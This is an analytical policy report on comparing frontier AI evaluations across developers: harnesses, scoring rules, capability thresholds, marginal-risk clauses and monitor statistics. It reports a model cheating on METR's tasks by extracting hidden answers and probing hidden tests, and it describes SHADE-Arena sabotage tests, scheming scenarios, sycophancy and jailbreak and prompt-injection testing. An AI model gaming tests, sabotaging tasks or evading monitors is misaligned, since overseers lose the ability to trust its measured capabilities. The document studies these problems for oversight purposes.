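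An evaluator can't make budgets equal by setting every model to "medium" effort, because each company decides what its own label means. A dollar limit is more uniform, but a strict one can cut off the runs with less reasoning first. On the Standard harness, Astra's run at maximum effort was its cheapest, at about $26,000, while the run with no reasoning cost almost $50,000. ARC Prize's testing policy caps a run at $10,000, but every cost ARC Prize lists for Astra is higher. A monitor would want to know whether the policy is out of date or ARC Prize made an exception.

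How refusals affect a score depends on what the test counts. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in its tests of factual accuracy. On one of these tests, OpenAI's own models nearly always attempted an answer, yet the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for its o3 and the two Claude models. Suppose two models each get 40% of the questions they attempt right, but one attempts all 100 questions and the other only 30. The first gets 40 right and 60 wrong, and the second gets 12 right and 18 wrong. A protocol that counts correct answers would make the first model look more than three times as knowledgeable, while one that counts false statements would make the second look more than three times as honest.

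In a dangerous-capability test, a refusal usually counts as a failure to do the task, so a model that is able to explain how to make a weapon but refuses can get the same score as a model that is unable to explain it. The difference matters if an attacker can bypass the refusals.

Safeguards outside the model, such as filters that block certain requests, have a similar effect. Leaving them on makes sense if the developer promised that its released product would be safe, but not if the test is meant to determine whether the model needs safeguards, because they would hide the capability that makes them necessary. Requiring every company to switch off its filters can also make the comparison unfair. If one company relies on filters and another trains its model to refuse, the rule removes only the first company's protection. Evaluators can get around this by also asking for a version of the model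 without trained refusals.

Some systems consist of many agents, which are copies of a model that work on a task at the same time and share what they find. Suppose one agent has a 20% chance of breaking into a computer. If ten agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A protocol that allows "one attempt" might count all ten agents as one attempt, which gives the system a large advantage over a single model. If the protocol instead limits total text, each agent gets a tenth of the budget and may fail at a task that needs long, continuous work. In practice, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are less independent and the gain from using ten agents is smaller than in this example. The gain is also smaller when nobody can easily tell which of the ten answers is right.

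### A scoring rule can decide the result

Even when evaluators give every model the same tasks and tools, they still have to choose how to count what the models do. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, faced this choice in June with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

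Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any public model it had evaluated on the same harness. METR's estimate for Sol depended almost entirely on how it scored those attempts.

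| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

According to Transformer, a score of 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos. A score of 270 hours would put it far ahead. To compare the models under the more generous rule, METR would have to rescore the others too, but the score of a model that seldom cheats would hardly change. Each rule is the same for every model, but the choice of rule most affects the score of the model that cheats most.

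No rule for scoring these attempts is clearly right. A model that steals the answer might or might not have been able to find it honestly. Counting every such attempt as a failure assumes that it never could, and counting every one as a success assumes that it always could. Sol's honest ability therefore probably lies between the two estimates, but that range is too wide to be of much use. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. The highest estimate is also far longer than any task in the test. For some purposes the cheating is useful evidence, because finding and exploiting bugs in a test environment is a skill that matters for cyberattacks.

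METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol's ability to improve AI had not reached the level that OpenAI's own safety framework classes as "Critical". Because the common test hadn't given a usable answer, METR based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, so it had to trust the company it was evaluating for part of its evidence.

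### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and each published its findings on 27 August. Because each company had built its tests around its own systems, the exercise came close to an experiment in how well those tests suit other systems. Both companies tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both relaxed some of the filters outside their models so that the tests could run.

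Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, report Anthropic's half of the exercise. In the largest test, a version of Claude played the user in over a thousand long conversations with each model, and another Claude model scored the tested model's behavior. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat Anthropic's models in most of the evaluations. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests, and every model except o3 was sycophantic (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) to some degree. But in a different test, in which another Claude model tried many short conversations, o3 did not do better than the Claude models.

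Anthropic had built and optimised its harness for Claude. The harness passed tool instructions to the models as ordinary text instead of through OpenAI's own mechanism, and it didn't keep their reasoning between turns. As a result, Bowman and colleagues write, GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of all transcripts, often claiming to use a tool and then stopping before they did. The researchers had to leave out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it didn't work with the interface their software supported best.

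One of the tests, SHADE-Arena, shows how a harness that suits a model poorly can make that model look safe. The model gets an ordinary task together with a harmful one, and has to complete both without a second model noticing the sabotage. Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to their harness, which held OpenAI's models back on the ordinary tasks too. They therefore divided each model's success at sabotage by its success at ordinary work. By that measure, o3 was still worse at sabotage than they expected, but o4-mini was better. A monitor who read only the raw scores would have underestimated the risk from o4-mini.

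OpenAI's tests also had biases, and not all of them favoured OpenAI. In one test, people had searched for conversations that could get particular models to abandon their original instructions, and OpenAI then replayed those conversations word for word to other models. The Claude models did better than o3, as OpenAI expected, because the conversations targeted its own models' weaknesses. In another test, OpenAI left out a type of instruction that only its own models accept, to make the comparison fairer. When those instructions were included, GPT-4.1's score rose above 0.75 and o3's above 0.98. The fairer comparison therefore showed less accurately how OpenAI's customers can use its models.

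The grading favoured OpenAI's models in at least one case. On a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that try to trick a model into breaking its rules), Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read the answers and concluded that most of this gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader, which recognised blunt refusals but often misjudged subtler ones. One prompt asked how a landlord could politely turn away families and disabled tenants. Sonnet 4 refused outright and passed. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants and explained that they must apply equally to everyone, but the grader marked this answer as a failure.

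OpenAI also ran 13 scenarios designed to elicit scheming, such as falsely claiming to have finished an impossible task. It ran each one 100 times and found almost no difference between the two companies' models, although it had developed nearly all the scenarios by testing them on its own smaller models. Turning on reasoning didn't reliably help, and Opus 4 did worse with it.

Neither company presents its results as a precise ranking. OpenAI says that unequal access and each company's familiarity with its own models make a fair comparison difficult. It thinks more standardised test software would make future exchanges easier. Such software would have prevented the tool errors if it had supported each company's way of calling tools.

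### The institutes' joint tests

Government institutes have no model of their own to favour, but their tests can also suit some systems better than others. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, until recently the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. Its first joint test was a trial on one model in November 2024. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes it as a proof of concept led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. The second test examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

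The third exercise tested agents (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the part on cybersecurity. For fraud and leaks, the institutes collected 158 tasks in English, mostly from public datasets, and translated them into eight other languages. They gave the tasks to a large closed model and a smaller open one. Two other models judged whether each agent had behaved safely, and human annotators checked those judgments.

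The institutes strictly standardised some conditions and deliberately varied others. Several of the original datasets used a language model to imitate the agent's tools, so the tools could respond differently each time. The institutes wrote fixed tools instead, to treat every language consistently. But when they translated the tools, they followed each language's coding habits as far as possible, because a literal copy of the English version would have been unrealistic. Even so, the test can't have been equally hard for both agents in every language, because the smaller model's developer claims support for only English, French and Hindi among the languages tested.

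The rules for passing also changed with the situation. The agent had to refuse if the user asked for something harmful, but if the request was harmless and an attacker had hidden a malicious instruction in a file, refusing the whole job counted as a failure. A very cautious model would do well on the first kind of task and badly on the second, so its overall pass rate would depend on how many of each the institutes had included. In tasks with vague instructions, an agent could also fail because it didn't manage to use the tools, so a failure didn't necessarily mean the agent was unsafe.

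Seah and colleagues acknowledge that the artificial tools made the test less realistic and that people can disagree about what a task was meant to achieve. Another weakness is that the annotators checking the judge models could see those models' verdicts while forming their own, which may have pulled them towards agreement. The exercise was mainly intended to learn how to test agents. Its results were secondary, and it wasn't designed to rank models. The report calls the models only A, B, C and D, so nobody could use it to check whether a particular company had kept a promise.

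In July 2026 the network published guidance for outside evaluators, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends that evaluators always score answers the same way for every model, but that they standardize how they obtain those answers, including the prompts and settings, only if that suits the purpose of the test. A prompt that works badly with a particular model reveals little about what that model could do with a better prompt.

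This division is sensible, but the first half is harder to follow than it sounds. OpenAI applied one automatic grader to every model, and the grader made more mistakes with Claude's style of refusal. METR also applies its usual rule on cheating to every model, and the rule had an unusually large effect on Sol. Evaluators need to check by hand whether a common scoring method makes more errors with some models than with others. NAAIMES recommends testing automatic graders against human judgement, and a separate sample from each model would work better for this than one pooled sample.

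### The same protocol or the same effort

A standard for frontier developers could require the same protocol for every system, with identical prompts, tools, memory and budget. Or it could require the same elicitation effort, so that evaluators work equally hard to get the best performance from each system and adapt the prompts and harness to it. Under either rule, all systems would be scored the same way.

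The best argument for using the same protocol is that it leaves testers little room to influence the result. Anyone with access to the model can rerun the test, and no company can gain by hiring cleverer engineers to build its harness. A harness can inflate a score, as The Decoder, a technology news site, reported when ARC-AGI-3 appeared. With a hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The high score reflected the builders' knowledge of the game more than the model's ability. A fixed protocol also lets researchers follow progress over time, because they can test next year's models on the same terms.

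Supporters of equal effort can point out that thresholds concern what a system can do when a skilled person uses it. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack won't use a neutral interface that discards the model's reasoning after every move. OpenAI makes a similar argument about commercial use when it recommends testing its models with the settings it uses in its own products. The argument is stronger for dangerous capabilities, because fit error could hide that a system has crossed a threshold.

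This rule is weak because nobody has a good way to measure effort. People who trained a model will get more out of it in forty hours than outsiders will. Developers can narrow that gap by sharing what they know, as OpenAI did when it gave METR a guide to setting up its harness for Sol. Evaluators can also tune too much and end up with prompts that work only on the test questions. NAAIMES asks them to record every change they make, the reason for it and its effect, which at least lets a reader judge whether one model received more attention than another.

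Developers also have more reason to look for the best settings when they want a high score. OpenAI had a strong incentive to find the two settings that tripled Sol's score on a prestigious puzzle test. It would have had no such incentive if the test had measured help with biological weapons and a high score had meant delaying a release. A rule of equal effort is therefore safest when someone other than the developer does the testing, or at least checks it.

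A monitor can use the same protocol for every system when a commitment requires ranking developers, as long as their systems are similar enough for the protocol to suit them all. When a commitment requires action at a threshold, equal effort on each system is more suitable because a model's best performance matters more than its rank.

### Reporting both

Evaluators can test each model with both a common harness and one adapted to it, and publish both scores. ARC Prize now does this. Its policy is to report and label the two kinds of result separately, and it makes its testing software public. The tasks, the scoring and the organisation running the test stay the same, so the difference between the scores comes mainly from the harness.

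Readers should compare a model's common score only with other models' common scores, which would have prevented the mistake in the coverage of Astra. They can use the adapted score to judge how close a model comes to a threshold. A large gap between a model's two scores is a warning that the common harness fits it badly and that its ranking may be wrong.

When there are two scores, a company can also choose to report the one it prefers. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, announces that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with 99.9%. On a test of dangerous capability, a company would be tempted to quote the lower score. A standard can guard against this by stating in advance which score counts for which purpose. For a threshold, the higher score should count, since an attacker can use whichever harness works better.

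Running every test twice costs more, considerably so for long tasks with tools. Monitors could limit paired runs to the few tests that bear on a threshold, where comparing the two results would also give them a simple check on the developer's effort. A company knows its own model better than anyone, so the model should normally score at least as well in the company's harness as in a generic one, as Astra did at every level of reasoning. If a developer reports that its model did worse on a bioweapons test in its own harness than in the common one, by more than chance would explain, a monitor should ask how hard the developer tried.

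## Can one threshold bind developers whose systems and releases differ?

Even when a score is fair to every model, a monitor also needs a threshold to know whether a developer's duties have begun. At Seoul, each developer promised to set its own. The companies have since set their thresholds at different levels, and some of the thresholds limit different things.

### How the present thresholds differ

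METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Nine contained capability thresholds and nine set conditions for halting a release, but the two groups weren't identical. Naver set such conditions without a capability threshold, and Magic had thresholds but no such conditions. Most frameworks covered biological weapons and cyberattacks, while Cohere's dealt with risks such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination.

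Even companies that address the same risk define it differently. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared three companies' wording on cyberattacks:

| Developer and level | What the threshold covers | Version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, High | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | 2 (April 2025) |
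| OpenAI, Critical | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction | 2 (April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | 3.0 (September 2025) |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | 3.4 (July 2026) |

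OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold describes how much harm a model would add compared with a world without generative AI. Suppose a model can break into a well-defended company network by itself, but each attempt needs so much computing power that few criminals would pay for it. The model would meet OpenAI's High threshold, but it might not meet Google DeepMind's because it would add little harm. Anthropic has no cyber threshold.

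Anthropic and Google DeepMind have revised their frameworks since the versions that Anterola and colleagues compared, but this gap remains. Anthropic had listed cyberattacks as a possible danger and postponed setting a threshold. It dropped the category in February 2026 and had not restored it by July. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, keeps a threshold for cyberattacks and adds a lower tier of "tracked" levels only for some other risks. OpenAI's version 2 is older, but in May OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

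These differences had a visible effect in April 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) tests models on TLO, a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classified the model as High, introduced safeguards and an access programme for trusted users, and published the results. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber rule. Anthropic could still restrict the model, but a monitor had no published threshold against which to judge its actions.

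The companies' wording is much closer on biological weapons. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the industry association Frontier Model Forum, lists the thresholds of its members Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the brief, these are mostly variations on the question of whether the model would significantly help people with little scientific training to obtain, make or use a biological weapon.

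This agreement has two gaps, as the Forum acknowledges. Nobody has defined "significantly", so each company has to use its own judgement. The companies also measured the model's help against different baselines. OpenAI used the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic at the time used online resources from 2023, while Amazon and Meta used whatever else was publicly available. A model that gives a novice substantial help over a fixed baseline like OpenAI's or Anthropic's crosses the threshold whenever it comes out, but under Amazon and Meta's baseline the same model might cross it one year and not the next, because other tools had improved.

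Companies can also change their reading of a threshold. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that, on a literal reading of its policy, many models already gave "significant help" towards novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic thought this reading missed the risk it had in mind. By July, the threshold in its policy was instead whether a model could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. A monitor who applied the July wording might find that no model had crossed the threshold, though many had under a literal reading of April's.

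### A common minimum

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold for all developers and a common procedure for measuring it. A company could set a stricter threshold for itself, but it would have to strengthen its safeguards before its model became more dangerous than the minimum threshold allowed.

Their argument for a common minimum is partly about competition. If one company adopts a weak or uncheckable threshold and still claims to have kept the same promise as its rivals, the rivals are under pressure to weaken theirs. A minimum would limit how far thresholds could weaken, and it would let a monitor ask every company the same question without first working out what each framework means. The law doesn't yet set such a minimum. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, penalises a developer for failing to follow its own framework, but not for missing a common minimum.

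To compare thresholds based on capability with thresholds based on harm, Anterola and colleagues convert both into expected harm. For each kind of attack they calculate:

**expected harm per year = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success**

They do this with and without AI and add up the differences across all kinds of attack. Then they multiply the total by a number that depends on how the developer releases the model. This multiplier is 1 for public access through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. It is lower for tighter access and higher for open weights, where the developer publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download, because users can then remove the safeguards or retrain the model.

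In an invented example, AI adds 1,000 attempted attacks a year, of which 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. Under public access, the added harm is 1,000 × 0.02 × $1 million = $20 million a year. If restricted access has a multiplier of 0.2 and open weights have one of 3, the same capability gives three results against a limit of $10 million:

| Release | Multiplier | Added harm per year | Within the limit? |
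| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted access | 0.2 | $4 million | Yes |
| Public access | 1 | $20 million | No |
| Open weights | 3 | $60 million | No |

So one limit can bind developers who release their models in different ways, without requiring the same conduct from all of them. Dividing the limit by the harm under public access gives the highest multiplier that complies. Here that is 0.5, so the developer would have to show that its restrictions remove at least half of the risk of public access.

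### Three risks, three results

For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues propose a provisional minimum, which a model reaches when it can complete the whole TLO attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. Testers would fix the harness and the number of attempts in advance and allow 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that models process) per attempt. The threshold has to include the token limit because models get further with more tokens, and one that never finishes with 100 million might finish with more. No model released before 2026 had completed the attack, but GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both have reached the minimum in April.

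One lucky attempt can still decide the result under Anterola and colleagues' statistical rule, which they designed to prevent this. The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, but with the kind of interval they chose (Clopper–Pearson), that is true whenever a model succeeds even once. For one success in ten attempts, the lower end is about 0.25%. Requiring it to exceed, say, 1% would fix this, but someone would then have to defend the 1%, and Anterola and colleagues chose zero partly to avoid that kind of argument.

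The proposal also includes higher levels for models that find software flaws on their own and for models that break into well-defended targets. These levels may now matter more for the leading companies. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) concluded that the company could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level, which has no equivalent at Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

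The companies' wording agrees more closely on biological weapons, but Anterola and colleagues set no figure there. They divide an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, and multiply the chances of getting through each. Current models help most with information and planning, which limits how much they can change the overall chance of success. If a group would succeed at the planning stage 80% of the time anyway, perfect help with planning raises its overall chance by only a quarter. The effect of AI therefore depends mainly on how much it helps with the physical and practical stages, and no externally validated test covers all six.

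In Anthropic's trials with experts, people who used Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on their written protocols as those without it. With Claude Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just below the level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a signal. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The trials were small, Anthropic reported no margins of error, and nobody else can repeat them, so the apparent rise and fall could be chance. Researchers can compare their estimates for cyberattacks with records of real breaches, but sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that there is almost nothing to compare with. Anterola and colleagues chose to give no number rather than one that nobody could check. They say the missing evidence is mainly experts' estimates of how much AI helps at each practical stage.

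The threshold for automated AI research limits the rate of progress instead of relying on an estimate of harm, because AI that speeds up its own development has no precedent and could make many other risks worse. A company reaches the minimum threshold if AI makes its models improve at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months.

They derive this from the companies' own thresholds. Anthropic's involves two years' progress in one year, or 12 extra months. OpenAI's involves progress at five times the 2024 rate "for several months". If "several" means three, that is 15 months' progress at the 2024 rate in three months, which is also 12 extra months. Google DeepMind's threshold refers only to progress "substantially accelerating", so it is compatible with either.

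However, the two thresholds are equivalent only over those periods. A company that doubled its pace for five years would gain five extra years of progress without triggering the five-times rule. The rule is a minimum, so Anthropic could keep its stricter threshold, but other companies could accelerate a great deal before the rule applied to them.

Anterola and colleagues tried the rule on Mythos Preview, using a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's models rose from 145 to 161 in the 134 days between Opus 4.5 and Mythos, or about 44 points a year. The earlier trend was about 16 points a year, so progress was 2.66 times as fast, which did not trigger the rule. This exceeds the doubling in Anthropic's own threshold, but that threshold covers a year rather than months and also requires that automation plausibly caused much of the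 increase.

Anthropic had already changed the wording when the paper appeared on 20 July. Since at least 8 July, its policy has required double the expected rate and also double the fastest rate it has seen, without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models. A translation between companies' thresholds needs updating whenever one of them revises its policy, and Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July.

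### Who sets the multiplier?

Anterola and colleagues say they estimated most of the inputs to the cyber calculation themselves. They start from an outside estimate of $500 billion a year in global cybercrime damage, which could be as low as $100 billion or as high as $1 trillion. They then divide this damage among ten kinds of attack and estimate how much a model like Mythos would increase each share. They take their reference level of $1 billion a year from SB 53, although the law applies that figure to a single incident.

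| Release | Multiplier | Estimated added harm per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Access for vetted users | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

Some multipliers vary with the attacker. For example, an identity check would stop most petty criminals, but a foreign intelligence service could pass it by posing as a legitimate customer.

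In these estimates, how a model is released affects the harm far more than its measured capability does. The harm from open weights is more than 400 times the harm from vetted access. Raising the success rate on TLO from GPT-5.5's 20% to Mythos's 60% increases the total only from $55.9 billion to $67.9 billion. A developer near the limit would therefore gain more by arguing that it vets its customers well than by disputing its test score. Evidence for that argument would have to include measurements that Anterola and colleagues did not have: how many impostors pass the identity checks, how often users get around the safeguards, and how easily somebody could steal the model's weights.

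Their conclusion about public access is fairly robust. Even with the lowest estimate of global damage, a Mythos-level model would add $13.6 billion a year, well above the reference level. When they assumed that defenders' use of AI cancels three quarters of the increase in common crimes such as phishing, the central figure fell only to $30.7 billion. The conclusion about vetted access is much weaker. It holds if vetting cuts exposure to below 1.5% of the level under public access. Their estimates imply about 0.5%, so the conclusion would change if the true figure were just over three times as high.

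The probability that an attack succeeds is also uncertain. Anterola and colleagues use 60% for attacks on large companies, based on Mythos's results on TLO. When they instead multiply separate estimates for each stage of an attack, they get 8.4%, and they do not explain the sevenfold difference.

A common table of multipliers would at least stop each company from choosing its own. But one company might give "vetted access" only to a few hundred security firms it has checked in person, while another might give it to anyone who uploads an identity document. A single multiplier would not suit both, so an outsider would have to measure how well each company's restrictions work.

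### The case for a capability threshold

A simple capability threshold avoids most of these problems. The Frontier Model Forum argues that capability thresholds are easier to measure than risk thresholds and are a better guide to danger than limits on training compute. A monitor needs one test and one agreed level, and can have the result before release. The result stays the same if the developer later opens the model to more customers or a thief copies its weights.

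Anterola and colleagues accept much of this. Their proposed cyber minimum is a capability threshold, and they write that it would remain in place even if the harm estimates changed. The minimum has to be independent of the estimates because the two don't agree. If a model never completes the TLO attack and the other estimates stay the same, the calculation still gives $49.9 billion of added harm under public access, mostly from phishing and other common crimes. A $1 billion harm limit would have applied to that model long before the capability minimum did.

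This also shows that a capability threshold can miss the more harmful release. By the same estimates, publishing that weaker model's weights would add almost $100 billion of harm a year, while giving vetted users access to Mythos would add $0.32 billion, yet the capability minimum would apply only to Mythos. These dollar figures are very uncertain, but a weaker model available to everyone could quite plausibly do more damage than a stronger one available to few people.

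The two approaches can work together if the capability threshold determines when a developer's duties begin and the form of release determines what those duties are. Every developer whose model reached the threshold would have to show that its safeguards suited its release. A company that keeps its model in-house would have to show that it can prevent theft. One that plans to publish the weights would have to prove the most, and do so before release, since it can't withdraw the model afterwards. A monitor could then use a common test to check whether a model has reached the threshold, and judge the safeguards separately for each company. Developers of weaker open models would need a lower threshold, at least for common crimes.

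### Marginal-risk clauses

A common threshold is less binding if a developer may excuse itself from it because of what its rivals have released. All three companies allow for this in some form by considering marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what other available models already make possible.

When a model has reached a threshold for misuse, Google DeepMind considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. It reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the risk added by its own release (the marginal risk) is probably low. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. Anthropic also allows itself to rely on marginal risk, but it must publish a comparison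 with its competitors, explain how this affected the decision, and acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. If the argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

In the invented example above, public release of the model added $20 million of harm a year, which was over the limit. If a rival has already published the weights of an equally capable model, most criminals who would have used the first developer's model can use the rival's instead. The first developer then calculates that its release would add only $2 million, so it complies, although neither its model nor its plans have changed. A third and fourth developer can make the same argument. The rival's release still causes $60 million of harm, and only the rival is in breach.

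A sensible reason for such clauses is that withholding a model prevents little harm if anyone can download an equivalent, and that it deprives people of the model's benefits. Anthropic made a similar point about its rivals when it dropped its promise to pause.

Marginal-risk clauses make a monitor's work much harder, however, because the monitor must compare several developers instead of checking one against a fixed requirement. The monitor has to know which models were available on the day of the decision, how capable they were on a common scale, and how well their safeguards worked. An error in rating a rival's model can wrongly excuse the developer being checked. The verdict can also depend on timing, since a release that would be a breach in March could be permissible in June if rivals had released comparable models by then.

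Anthropic has another commitment that depends on its competitors but makes its duties stricter. It applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In that case, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. To check this, a monitor would need to know about competitors' unreleased models and what Anthropic believed about them.

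A common minimum could avoid this dependence by using a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a stated year. The calculation by Anterola and colleagues also avoids it by comparing each model with a world without AI, so a rival's release doesn't lower the result. This method would attribute much of the same harm to every developer with an equivalent model, so the results can't be added up to find total harm, but the overlap doesn't matter for deciding who needs safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a fixed baseline may become too rigid as the world changes. The signatories could address this by updating the baseline year on an agreed schedule and allowing arguments about marginal risk only for safeguards beyond the minimum.

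## When does a common measure make a breach easier to detect?

A common test can improve the accuracy of the comparisons that marginal-risk clauses require and reduce the accuracy of checks against a fixed minimum. A small calculation with invented numbers shows when this happens.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Suppose that every model has a true level of some dangerous capability, measured in points. If each developer uses its own protocol, a score consists of

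**true capability + protocol error + noise**

where noise is chance variation between runs. If all developers use a common protocol, a score consists of

**true capability + shared error + fit error + noise**

The shared error is the same for everyone, while the fit error differs between systems. Assume all these errors are independent and follow a bell curve centred on zero. The spread (standard deviation) is b for protocol error, c for shared error, d for fit error and e for noise. About two thirds of the errors of each kind fall within one spread of zero.

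Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. With separate protocols, the difference between two developers' scores has a spread of √(2(b² + e²)). With a common protocol, the shared error c cancels and the spread is √(2(d² + e²)), so the common protocol improves the comparison whenever d is smaller than b, however large c is. When a monitor checks one developer against a threshold, the shared error does not cancel. The spread is then √(b² + e²) with the developer's own protocol and √(c² + d² + e²) with the common one, so the common protocol helps only if c² + d² is smaller than b².

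Let e = 2, b = 8 and c = 5, and let d be 2 if the two developers' systems are similar and 10 if they are not. A spread of b = 8 is plausible. In the database that Reuel and colleagues compiled, three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500 covered a range of 14 points, which is about the average range that three separate protocols would produce with these values, though that example may be unusually bad.

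Suppose a developer releases a model with weak safeguards and justifies them by claiming that the model is no more capable than a rival's, when it is 10 points more capable. The monitor sets its alarm so that an innocent developer would trigger it 5% of the time. The lower half of the table gives the same calculation for a model that is 10 points over a threshold.

| | Separate protocols | Common protocol, similar systems | Common protocol, dissimilar systems |
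| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spread of the difference between two developers | 11.7 | 4.0 | 14.4 |
| Gap needed for an alarm | 19.2 | 6.6 | 23.7 |
| Chance of catching a 10-point gap | 22% | 80% | 17% |
| Spread of one developer's score | 8.2 | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| Chance of catching a 10-point breach of a threshold | 33% | 54% | 22% |

With separate protocols, the monitor has to ignore any measured gap below 19 points, so it misses most true gaps of 10 points. A common protocol that suits both systems lets it act on a measured gap of 7 points, but one that suits them badly works slightly worse than separate protocols. A common protocol helps the threshold check less because the shared error stays in the score.

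If d is between about 6.2 and 8, the common protocol improves the comparison but worsens the threshold check. At d = 7, it raises the share of 10-point gaps that the monitor catches from 22% to 25%, and lowers the share of threshold breaches caught from 33% to 30%. Both changes are small, but with a larger shared error the monitor would miss more breaches. If c were 8 or more, the common protocol would worsen the threshold check even if it suited every system perfectly.

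Repeating a test doesn't help much, because it averages out only the noise. Removing all the noise would reduce the spread of the difference between dissimilar systems only from 14.4 to 14.1. A monitor also needs to know how well the protocol fits the systems. If the monitor assumes that two systems are similar and sets its alarm at 6.6 points, but they are dissimilar, it will accuse 32% of innocent developers.

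The bell curve centred on zero is a simplification, because a harness that suits a model badly usually lowers its score, as GPT-6 Astra's results showed. A monitor that knows the average shortfall can add it back to the score, so the spreads here represent only the part of each error that the monitor can't predict.

### A developer that picks its own test

These figures assume that a developer runs one test of its own and reports the result. If it instead tries five equally defensible protocols and publishes the lowest score, that score will be about 1.16b, or 9 points, too low on average, because the lowest of five draws from a bell curve is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. A model 10 points over a threshold would then appear less than 1 point over it. The monitor would flag a breach only if all five scores were high enough, and the chance of that is 0.33⁵, or about 0.4%.

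The monitor can't add 9 points to every score, because an honest developer that ran a single test would then look more dangerous than it is. The monitor also usually doesn't know how many tests a developer ran. If two rivals both report the lowest of five scores, their understatements roughly cancel when the scores are compared, but if only one of them does, the honest one looks more dangerous by comparison.

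A common protocol removes most of this choice. A developer could still run it five times and publish the lowest score, but this would exploit only the noise and lower the published score by 2.3 points. So a common protocol can be worth having even where it fits badly, as long as developers don't train their models to do poorly on it. With dissimilar systems, it catches 22% of threshold breaches, which is worse than honest separate testing but far better than 0.4%.

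### When compliance pays

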